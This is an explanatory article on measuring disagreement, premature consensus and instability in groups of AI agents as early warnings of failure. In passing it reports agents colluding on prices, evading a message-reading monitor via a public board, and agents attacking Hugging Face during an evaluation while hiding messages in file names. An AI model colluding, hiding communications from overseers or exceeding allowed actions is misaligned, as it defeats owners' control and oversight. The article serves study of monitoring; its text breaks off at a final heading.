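# Early-warning indicators for disagreement and instability in groups of AI agents

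## What the indicators are meant to warn of, and how a warning is scored

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. An agent group is two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same files, resources or market. Researchers mostly call this a multi-agent system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, whether it is a message, a call to a program or a shared folder.

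A group of agents can fail even when each agent does its own job well. The agents may wait for one another indefinitely, undo each other's work or settle on a wrong answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways this can happen inside a single organisation, from misread messages to agents that reinforce one another's errors until the whole group shares them.

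An early-warning indicator is a quantity that an observer can compute while the group is running and that should change before a failure occurs. It differs from what risk managers call a risk factor, which is a condition that makes failure more likely. For example, all the agents running on the same model is a risk factor that anyone can know about before the group starts. An indicator has to change during the run to give someone a reason to step in at a particular moment.

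### Common forms of agent group

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In each round, every agent speaks or acts once. In a hierarchy, a manager agent (often called an orchestrator) splits a job into pieces and assigns them to subordinates. Peers may also share a codebase. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that had twelve hours to build a fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. Agents can also trade in a market. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight competing sellers with identical costs set their own prices.

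The available measurements depend on how the agents interact. A debate yields a full set of answers every round, so an observer can count how many agents agree. A shared codebase yields a record of proposed, accepted and abandoned changes, while a market may yield only prices.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent starts several workers. Much of what researchers know about indicators therefore comes from experiments rather than from groups in daily commercial use.

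### Disagreement, conflict and instability

Disagreement means agents give different answers, plans or claims at the same moment. For example, two agents might say a bridge opened in 1932 while a third says 1923.

Conflict means agents act to block, exploit or undo one another's work. Two agents that keep deleting each other's changes to a file are in conflict, even if neither has stated an opinion. Anthropic observed severe conflict when it gave three agents incompatible tasks on one codebase.

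A group is unstable when its behavior swings, drifts or changes abruptly over time instead of settling. Suppose two purchasing agents stock the same shelf, and each reacts to an empty shelf by ordering enough to fill it. The shelf overflows, both stop ordering, and it runs empty again. The agents have the same goal and the same beliefs about the shelf, so there is no disagreement or conflict to observe. Something similar happened when Anthropic's agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they began polling the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

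Disagreement is often the reason for using a group, and is not a failure in itself. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. On most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, and only groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%. An alarm triggered by every dissenting view would have flagged an agent that used its own facts to argue for the right option. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case, in which criticism from peers wore down a correct minority view.

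### What counts as a failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

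They define conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. They cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. They acknowledge in a footnote that this definition is wider than usual, since it covers any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another (an outcome off the Pareto frontier). Agents that empty a lake are therefore in conflict even if none of them interferes with another's fishing. The narrower definition given above is more useful for early warning, because an observer can count acts of blocking and undoing in the log.

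Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else or that the agents' owners do not want. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a newer case, in which OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation used file names in a compromised package manager to leave each other hidden messages. A colluding group may agree quickly and never quarrel, so signals that would reveal miscoordination or conflict may not reveal collusion.

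Hammond and colleagues treat "destabilising dynamics", such as feedback loops and abrupt phase transitions, as a risk factor that can lead to any of these failures, rather than as a failure in its own right. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make instability more central in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. They posit a boundary beyond which a group becomes unstable even though every member remains well behaved, and they suggest measures for studying it, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. They left testing those measures to later work.

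Another way to sort failures is to study traces, the recorded sequences of a group's messages, tool calls and actions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

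The failure rates they report run from 41% for AG2, a toolkit for building groups of agents, to 86.7% for AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps. They warn that the rates are not directly comparable because the systems were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems. The agents also ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a group would fail in late 2026.

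The categories have probably held up better than the rates, though they fit some groups better than others. Cemri and colleagues studied agents with a common manager and workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that serve different principals (the people or firms they act for) and keep private records. Some of the 14 modes, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, do not arise there because they require a shared process. A count of repeated steps might so be a decent indicator inside one company's system but useless between the agents of two companies. A failed run can also fit more than one category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because several causes often interact.

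### Prediction, detection and attribution

Research on agent failures covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. Prediction means judging during a run whether it will fail later. Detection means noticing that something is going wrong now. Attribution means trying to identify, after a run has failed, which agent and which step were responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failed run to its decisive error, the earliest mistake by one agent at one step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The test keeps everything before the mistake the same and lets the rest of the run follow from the correction. Three experts marked these errors in failure logs from 127 systems. Each spent between 23 and 31 hours on the work, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method, using models from early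 2025, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Every log in the collection ends in failure, which matters more for early warning than those scores do. A method that does well on these logs might still raise false alarms on most healthy runs, and the collection has no healthy runs on which to check this.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added verified sound runs and moved the search for the decisive error into runs still in progress. At each step its auditor, a small language model, reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. Raising an alarm counts as detecting the mistake, which has already happened, and as predicting the failed outcome, which has not.

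In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predict failure directly. After every step, their monitor estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the warning horizon. In one example, the first alert came at step 13 and the run failed at step 20. Their data cover language-model agents in general, not groups in particular, but the same scoring works for both.

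### Scoring a warning

Ten invented runs are enough to show how warnings are scored. Suppose an indicator produces a score between 0 and 1 in every round, and a warning goes out when the score first reaches a threshold of 0.55.

| Run | Highest score | Round of warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3 | failed in round 9 |
| B | 0.90 | 5 | failed in round 7 |
| C | 0.80 | 4 | sound |
| D | 0.70 | 8 | failed in round 8 |
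| E | 0.60 | 6 | sound |
| F | 0.50 | none | sound |
| G | 0.40 | none | failed in round 10 |
| H | 0.30 | none | sound |
| I | 0.20 | none | sound |
| J | 0.10 | none | sound |

Precision is the share of warnings that are right. Five runs triggered a warning and three of them failed, so precision is 60%. Recall is the share of failures that had a warning. Four runs failed and all but run G had a warning, so recall is 75%. Many papers also give a false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs that triggered a warning, which here is two of six, or 33%. This differs from the share of warnings that are wrong, which is two of five, or 40%.

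Lead time is the gap between the warning and the failure. It is six rounds in run A, two in run B and zero in run D. The warning in run D counts in full towards precision and recall, yet it leaves no time to act. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that some of the older methods they used for comparison caught most failed runs, but only shortly before the end.

Researchers can measure lead time in steps, minutes or money as well as rounds. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) measures it in tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for. In failed runs with a warning, the agents used between 47% and 64% of the tokens after the first warning, depending on the level of the task. An operator who stopped the run at that warning could have saved roughly that share of the spending.

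Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. At 0.85, only runs A and B trigger a warning, which raises precision to 100% but cuts recall to 50%. At 0.35, the indicator catches all four failures, but three of its seven warnings are false. Lowering the threshold can also make a warning come earlier, but never later. Choosing the right threshold requires some idea of how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless interruption. Huang and colleagues chose theirs by aiming for false alarms on about 10% of successful runs.

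AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the indicator ranks a random failing run above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four failures and six sound runs make 24 pairs. Runs A and B score higher than all six sound runs, D scores higher than five, and G higher than three. That puts 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of about 0.83. When AUROC is computed from each run's highest score, as it is here, a score that peaks in the final round counts as much as one that peaks in the second, so the result does not reflect how early the warning came.

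The base rate is the share of all runs that fail, here 40%. It is the baseline for judging precision, because an alarm that sounds on every run has a precision equal to the base rate and a recall of 100%. On the AppWorld runs of Cemri and colleagues, such an alarm would have been right 86.7% of the time without measuring anything. When failures are rare, even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms.

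### The signals

The candidates for early warning fall into seven families.

- Agents' answers, plans or claims diverge, which an observer can measure by counting votes or comparing texts.
- Agreement comes too early, before anyone has checked the evidence or the dissenting answers.
- Negotiation drags on, or work stalls while agents wait for one another.
- An agent misreports, which means that it makes a false statement about its preferences, information or intentions.
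- Agents' moves against one another escalate, each harsher or harder to reverse than the one before.
- The group's behaviour drifts over many rounds, or it recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down.
- Activity logs depart from the pattern of normal runs, sometimes in ways that nobody thought to define beforehand.

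## Disagreement between agents' answers

An observer can measure disagreement in a debate by comparing the agents' answers, without following their reasoning or knowing which answer is right. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) define a set of such measures and test whether high scores go with wrong results.

### The measures, with an example

Suppose five agents, A to E, have to say when a bridge opened. At first A, B and C answer 1932, while D and E answer 1923. After one round of discussion D switches to 1932, and after a second round E does too.

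| | Answer 1932 | Answer 1923 | Pairs that differ | Pairwise conflict | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion (round 0) | A, B, C | D, E | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| After round 1 | A, B, C, D | E | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| After round 2 | all five | none | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Pairwise conflict is the share of pairs of agents that give different answers in a round. Write aᵢ(t) for agent i's answer after round t, N for the number of agents, and d(x, y) for a function that is 1 when two answers differ and 0 when they match. Then

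C(t) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ d(aᵢ(t), aⱼ(t)), over all pairs i < j.

Tang and colleagues define inter-agent uncertainty as the average of C(t) over all rounds, including round 0. In the example, it is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or 0.33.

Two other measures follow each agent over time. The flip rate counts how often agents change their answers from one round to the next, and the belief revision rate is the share of agents that end with a different answer from the one they started with. For a debate of T rounds,

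F = 1/(N(T − 1)) · Σ d(aᵢ(t), aᵢ(t + 1)), over all agents and t = 1 to T − 1,

M = 1/N · Σ d(aᵢ(0), aᵢ(T)), over all agents.

Agents D and E both changed their answers, so M is 0.4. F is only 0.2 because its sum starts at round 1, so it counts E's switch but misses D's, which happened when D first saw the other agents' answers. An agent that changes its answer after round 1 and later changes it back raises F but not M. Tang and colleagues define intra-agent uncertainty as a weighted average of the two, λF + (1 − λ)M.

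Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If p(y) is the share of agents that give answer y,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), over all answers y.

With logarithms to base 2, the 3–2 split has an entropy of −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or 0.97 bits. Tang and colleagues divide this by log K, where K is the number of candidate answers, so that the maximum is 1. The score stays at 0.97 with two candidates but falls to 0.49 with four. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) instead divides by the logarithm of the number of answers collected, which gives 0.42 for five agents. An entropy threshold taken from a paper should therefore be used with that paper's divisor.

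Finally, leave-one-out instability is the share of agents whose removal would change the majority decision:

L = 1/N · Σ d(decision of all agents, decision without agent i), over all agents.

When the vote is 4–1 or 5–0, removing any one agent doesn't change the result, so L is 0. When the vote is 3–2, removing A, B or C leaves a 2–2 tie, so L is 0.6 if the tie is broken in favor of 1923 and 0 if it is broken in favor of 1932.

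System-level uncertainty is the average of three numbers: the normalised entropy, L, and an indicator that is 1 if any agent still dissents and 0 otherwise. The main text describes the entropy as covering all rounds, but the formal definitions in the appendix use only final-round answers. By those definitions, a debate that stopped at 4–1 would score (0.72 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.57. The bridge debate ended 5–0 and scores 0, as it would have if all five agents had settled on the wrong year.

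### Answers in free text

These formulas work only if an observer can tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers or multiple-choice letters. With free text, the observer must first group the answers by meaning, so that "it opened in 1932" and "the opening took place in 1932" count as one answer.

The usual way to check whether two answers mean the same thing is to ask a second model whether each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* puts two answers in the same group only if the model gives implication a probability above 0.5 in both directions. "It opened in March 1932" implies "it opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so the two go in separate groups. The entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy.

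Researchers developed semantic entropy for repeated answers from a single model. *CoE* (2026) points out that computing it separately for each agent in a group can miss disagreement between agents. If each agent gives the same answer every time, each scores zero, even when different agents give different answers. The observer has to pool the agents' answers before grouping them by meaning.

Grouping also adds errors. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model's grouping matched a human rater's on 80% to 84% of pairs. Five agents' answers make ten pairs, so about two could be wrong at that rate. A 3–2 split has only two fewer matching pairs than a 4–1 split.

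### Do failed debates show more disagreement?

Tang and colleagues ran five-round debates among five agents, using the open models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3n-E4B, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-4. A majority vote settled each debate. The groups correctly answered 68.4% of questions from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), 71.8% from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 75.4% from CommonsenseQA.

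On GSM8K, system-level uncertainty averaged 0.67 in debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.09 in those that ended in a right one. All three kinds of uncertainty were higher in failed debates on all three benchmarks. In tests with Qwen agents, system-level uncertainty correlated most strongly with accuracy, at −0.82 on GSM8K, −0.79 on TruthfulQA and −0.76 on CommonsenseQA.

Given the definitions, much of the gap on GSM8K is that groups which failed had usually not reached agreement. A unanimous ending scores 0 and no ending can score above 1, so the failed debates' mean of 0.67 implies that at least two thirds of them ended with someone still dissenting. An ending with any dissent scores at least a third of a point, so no more than about 27% of the successful debates can have ended that way.

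Tang and colleagues also altered one agent so that it introduced plausible errors into the debate. The correlations became slightly stronger. When they kept only the half of the debates with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy rose to as much as 100%. But the uncertainty scores are less informative once faulty agents have a majority. Altering three agents instead of two cut accuracy on GSM8K from 41.8% to 9.4% but raised system-level uncertainty only from 0.55 to 0.61.

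These scores give no advance warning, because an observer can't compute any of them until the agents are ready to vote. System-level uncertainty needs the final answers, inter-agent uncertainty averages over every round, and the belief revision rate compares the first answer with the last. The scores could still help someone decide whether to trust the result, and Tang and colleagues also used them to train agents to disagree less. They report correlations and differences in means, not precision or recall at a threshold, so the number of false alarms an operator would face is hard to estimate. The share of alarms that are false would also depend on how often the groups fail, and these groups failed on nearly a third of grade-school maths problems, far more than leading models would in late 2026.

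### Reading disagreement in the first round

Disagreement seems to work best as an early warning when it is measured before the agents see one another's answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. When the models voted before seeing one another's verdicts, the majority was right on 65.3% of the pieces that split them 4–3 and on 85.5% of the rest. Each model then saw the other verdicts, with short excerpts of the reasoning. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The share of wrong decisions with at least one dissenting vote fell from two thirds before the discussion to zero after three rounds.

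Shu could not follow the other 309 pieces of code because at least one model gave an unreadable reply, and this happened mostly with code the models disagreed about. Of the pieces that dropped out in the first round of discussion, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. A monitor that skips unreadable replies would therefore miss many of the cases where the models disagree most, which are the most important to catch.

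In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) compare how well early and late agreement predict a correct answer. Their system collects eight answers to a medical exam question from one small model. If the answers conflict, it looks up evidence and tries again, until all eight agree or eight rounds have passed. First-round agreement predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 on three benchmarks. Final agreement scored about 0.51, close to chance. The system stops as soon as the answers match, so right and wrong final answers mostly show similar levels of agreement.

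This result is compatible with the large gap that Tang and colleagues found, though it seems to conflict with it. Tang's groups apparently often finished five rounds without agreeing, which left some disagreement to measure. The same final score would be nearly useless in a group that stops at unanimity, or whose members give in as fast as Shu's did.

Wang and colleagues gained little by waiting for the full record. On one benchmark, a score built from 34 features of the whole process reached an AUROC of 0.696, while the entropy of the first-round answers alone reached 0.681. This is encouraging for early warning, although 0.681 is a weak signal. First-round entropy also can't flag questions on which all the agents start with the same wrong answer.

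*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) comes closest to testing a first-round warning. In its debates, three copies of one model answer a multiple-choice question and then discuss it for three rounds. Among 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority, initial disagreement predicted which groups would end up with a wrong majority (AUROC 0.878).

 

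That figure mostly reflects the small size of the groups. With three agents, a correct majority is usually either 3–0 or 2–1, and a 2–1 majority can be lost when just one agent switches. The test also leaves out debates that begin with a wrong majority, where disagreement can be a good sign. In 6,525 debates among open models, discussion overturned 251 correct majorities and corrected 804 wrong ones. During a run, an observer doesn't know whether the majority is correct.

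*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shows that disagreement alone can be a poor warning sign. Its simplest rule, tested on 304 debates, was to warn whenever the agents' answers differed. The rule caught 97% of the debates in which agents later agreed too early, but only 45% of its warnings were right. About 44% of the debates had this problem, so warning in every debate would have worked about as well. A model trained on disagreement, answer changes, oscillation and stated confidence reached 60% precision and 69% recall when predicting one round ahead.

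A first-round version of the scores in *The Value of Variance* could use only the agents' independent answers, which rules out the flip rate and the belief revision rate because they need later rounds. It would have to predict wrong final answers, at a stated false-alarm rate, on questions and models not used to choose the threshold. It should also predict them better than simpler signs that a question is hard. Wang and colleagues found that their measures of how agreement developed closely tracked such signs, including how much evidence the system had looked up. The hardest requirement is to separate disagreement that discussion will resolve correctly from disagreement that will lead the group away from a right answer, and none of these studies shows that a first-round score can do this.

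### What makes agents disagree

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that had to find a path through a maze. Each agent's map hid about half the cells. The agents could talk freely, but a move counted only if both agreed on it. Most of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both partial maps.

Davidson and colleagues studied disagreement in 53 pairings of 13 models, using two language models to label the transcripts. The labels divided disagreements into two categories. The first was factual disputes, about what a cell contained or whether a move was legal. The second covered strategy, such as which way to go, and grounding, which means establishing that both agents use words and coordinates the same way. Agents disagreed in about half of the runs.

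A logistic regression on 2,628 runs estimated how each feature of a pairing changed the odds of disagreement, with the other features held constant. The odds for two copies of the same model were 0.60 times those for a mixed pair. For example, if a mixed pair had a 50% chance of disagreeing, a comparable identical pair would have about a 38% chance. This pattern may not hold in debates. In Tang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, average pairwise conflict was slightly higher among five copies of one model (0.178 to 0.198) than in the mixed group (0.172).

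Disagreements involving more capable models were less often about facts and more often about strategy or grounding. Among runs with a disagreement, the odds of a factual dispute were 41% lower when the opening model was strong rather than medium. The odds of a dispute over strategy or grounding were 61% higher with a strong model in second position and 44% higher with a strong opener, though the statistical support for the 44% figure was weaker. If the trend has continued since the 2025 models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, a monitor that checks only for contradictory facts will miss a growing share of disputes.

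The labels behind that shift are the least reliable in the study. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72 for whether any disagreement occurred and 0.70 for factual disputes, but only 0.48 for disputes over strategy or grounding. Davidson and colleagues think the direction of the result is probably right but advise caution about the exact odds.

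A pair of agents can have few disputes and still work badly together. In one run, two copies of Grok 3 gave coordinates in opposite orders, one putting the row first and the other the column. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not obvious. The agents could agree on a pair of numbers and mean different cells, and a comparison of their answers would have found no disagreement. Open disagreement helped in another run, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move, Grok 3 Mini went back over the map with it, and the two carried on.

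How carefully the agents established a shared understanding may be a better sign. Davidson and colleagues scored each pairing on whether the agents shared their maps, merged them, and agreed on the start and goal. The score correlated with performance at 0.69 across the 53 pairings. Some of these steps happen in the opening messages, but the researchers scored complete transcripts and did not test whether the score could forecast performance.

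### When to call in a human

In some tasks there may be no single right answer, and the sensible response to disagreement is to ask a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether the pattern of disagreement shows when to ask. Five agents running on the same model decided whether to keep or remove online comments. Each had instructions to emphasise a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

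Each agent also wrote a justification. Software converted each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed the average similarity across the ten pairs of justifications. Wawer and Chudziak sorted 1,000 comments by whether the justifications were similar and whether at least four of the five agents voted the same way. The last column shows the disagreement among the people who originally rated the comments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

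| Justifications | Votes | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 4–1 or 5–0 | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | 4–1 or 5–0 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | 3–2 | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | 3–2 | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments where the agents raised similar considerations but reached opposite verdicts. All four patterns together identified the quarter of comments that most divided people with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the votes. A classifier trained on examples of human disagreement reached 0.73. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 for the patterns and 0.50 for vote entropy.

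The votes alone are a poor guide partly because 3–2 splits were so common. If every comment with a 3–2 split had gone to a moderator, the moderator would have reviewed 762 of the 1,000 comments, and at most about a third of those could have been in the most divisive quarter.

Wawer and Chudziak treat comments on which the agents agree for similar reasons as candidates for automatic decisions. But people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones on which the agents agreed for different reasons. This could be chance, since there were only 41 comments in the group, but it is a reason to be careful about automating those decisions.

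The method also depends on giving the agents different perspectives. When all five had the same instructions, it no longer outperformed a simple measure of how much their justifications differed. With the original instructions, it still outperformed that measure on two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3.

All of this predicts where people will disagree, which is not quite the same as predicting where a human reviewer would help. Wawer and Chudziak did not run a trial with moderators. They describe one comment that accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying what "we" had built. The agents focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it, and the human raters were divided too. They may have disagreed because their values conflicted or because nobody could tell which group the comment meant.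 If the problem was the unnamed group, a moderator with no more context than the agents could not identify it either.

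## Agreement reached too early

When every agent gives the same answer, pairwise conflict and entropy are both zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers use the term "premature consensus" for agreement reached without proper checking. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree on a wrong answer from the start. Agents may also begin with different answers and drop the right one after seeing that most of the others disagree with it.

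### Shared errors

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make nearly identical choices, even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents in a swarm could each build anything impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

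A shared taste in titles is harmless, but a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence when agents make the same errors. Suppose five agents each get a question wrong 20% of the time. All five would be wrong on about one question in 3,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in five if they always erred together. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than the ones that shared a taste in titles, because their contexts and underlying models will differ.

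Using different models helps less than one might hope. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three different small models with debates among three copies of one. Most of the mixed groups scored between the worst and the best single-model group. The results in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) are more favorable to mixing. That paper treats agents like interacting particles in a magnet, and finds that a small bias they all share can lock the whole group into a biased consensus when their answers vary little from one sample to the next. This happened less often in mixed groups.

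Li, Duan and colleagues also read 100 failed debates and sorted them by cause. In 65%, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls collective delusion. In another 17%, a correct answer came up during the debate but was not chosen in the final selection step. The remaining 18% combines debates in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus with debates that decayed into repetition or formatting errors. By this count, shared errors caused more failures than correct agents giving in. Telling those two causes apart takes judgement, though, and the paper does not report whether a second reader would have sorted the cases the same way.

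In a market, uniform behaviour can amount to collusion. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, each AI seller had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, they still colluded, using a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

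A monitor that reads messages would have found nothing in that second version. Matching prices would not have proved collusion either, because sellers with identical costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard. Competition pushes that price down towards cost, so an observer would need to track the margin as well as the similarity of prices. This is easy in an experiment with a known wholesale price and harder in a real market. Uniform behaviour can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards.

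### Yielding to the majority

In Shu's experiment, seven models judged pieces of code, and one round of discussion made nearly every verdict unanimous. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority that the model had just seen. This looks like plain conformity, which Shu tested by asking the models to decide again under other conditions and comparing how much of the rise in unanimity each one reproduced.

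| What each model saw before deciding again | Share of the rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Other models' verdicts and reasoning | 100% |
| Other models' verdicts only | 91.5% |
| Nothing from the other models | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |

Most of the convergence happened even when the models reconsidered their verdicts without seeing anything from their peers. The models also followed the majority. When Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the resulting changes went towards the random majority. Seeing the reasoning as well as the verdicts made little difference, raising unanimity by 4.3 percentage points.

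A group can become unanimous without many changes of opinion. In Shu's first round of discussion, the models changed just 11.8% of their verdicts. With seven models, that is about 0.8 changes per piece of code, which is often enough to remove a lone dissenter. Low rates of change in other studies therefore don't rule out early agreement. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents still held their initial option at the end of a debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. When the researchers forced one agent in a pair to object, the other changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the objection.

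In two-round debates among three agents, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*) found that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. The debates used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in various combinations, and agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it did not significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them.

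The effect of debate varied by task. On CommonsenseQA, all ten combinations scored 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points lower after debate than they would have by voting on their first answers. On GSM8K, six of the ten scored higher after debate. The models were small and are now old, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

When agents reach consensus, they usually settle on the answer most of them started with. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), when three agents began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous, they chose the initial majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions. Friendliness between agents may add to the pressure to agree. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that giving agents more positive relations with one another raised the share of initially disputed questions that ended in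 a unanimous wrong answer from 11.2% to 32.0%. The rate at which correct 2–1 majorities turned into wrong consensus did not clearly change, so the increase must have come from groups that started with a wrong majority or with three different answers.

Agents can also yield to their peers outside debates. Anderson reports that OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, although these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

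An agent that gives in to its peers may still keep track of its own reasoning. In a set-up modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments with people, *Silent Dissent* (2026) placed agents among scripted peers that all asserted the same wrong answer. Internal activations recorded as the agents replied showed that, in all four models tested, those that gave in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. A monitor with access to a model's internals might one day use this to tell real agreement from giving in, but an observer who sees only the messages can't. Resistance can also be fragile, as Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not.

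### Facts that only one agent holds

Agreement is especially misleading when the agents hold different information. In Anthropic's hidden-information experiment, only one of the four agents knew each decisive fact. Groups running on most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 episodes, compared with about 85% for groups on Mythos 5. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so on most models a majority vote for an option was evidence against it.

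Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people often keep an unshared fact to themselves or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools so that they have something to contribute. Anthropic's result suggests that this is not enough unless the group also uses what each member knows. An operator who knows which facts each agent received could count how many of those facts the agents mention before they vote. The count could serve as an early warning, but Anthropic reports only the outcomes of the votes.

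*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a general argument for why consensus can lose information. Suppose a judge has some initial information X₀ and must work out the right answer Y from the agents' messages M. A consensus rule Φ passes on only the points on which the agents agree. Then

I(Y; Φ(M) | X₀) ≤ I(Y; M | X₀),

where I measures how much the messages reduce the judge's uncertainty about Y, given X₀. The inequality holds because Φ(M) is computed from M alone and can't add anything to it. The gap between the two sides is the information in the disagreements that the agreed points do not already supply. An ideal judge therefore never does better by seeing only the points of agreement. A real judge might, if the discarded arguments were persuasive and wrong.

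### How common it is in failed debates

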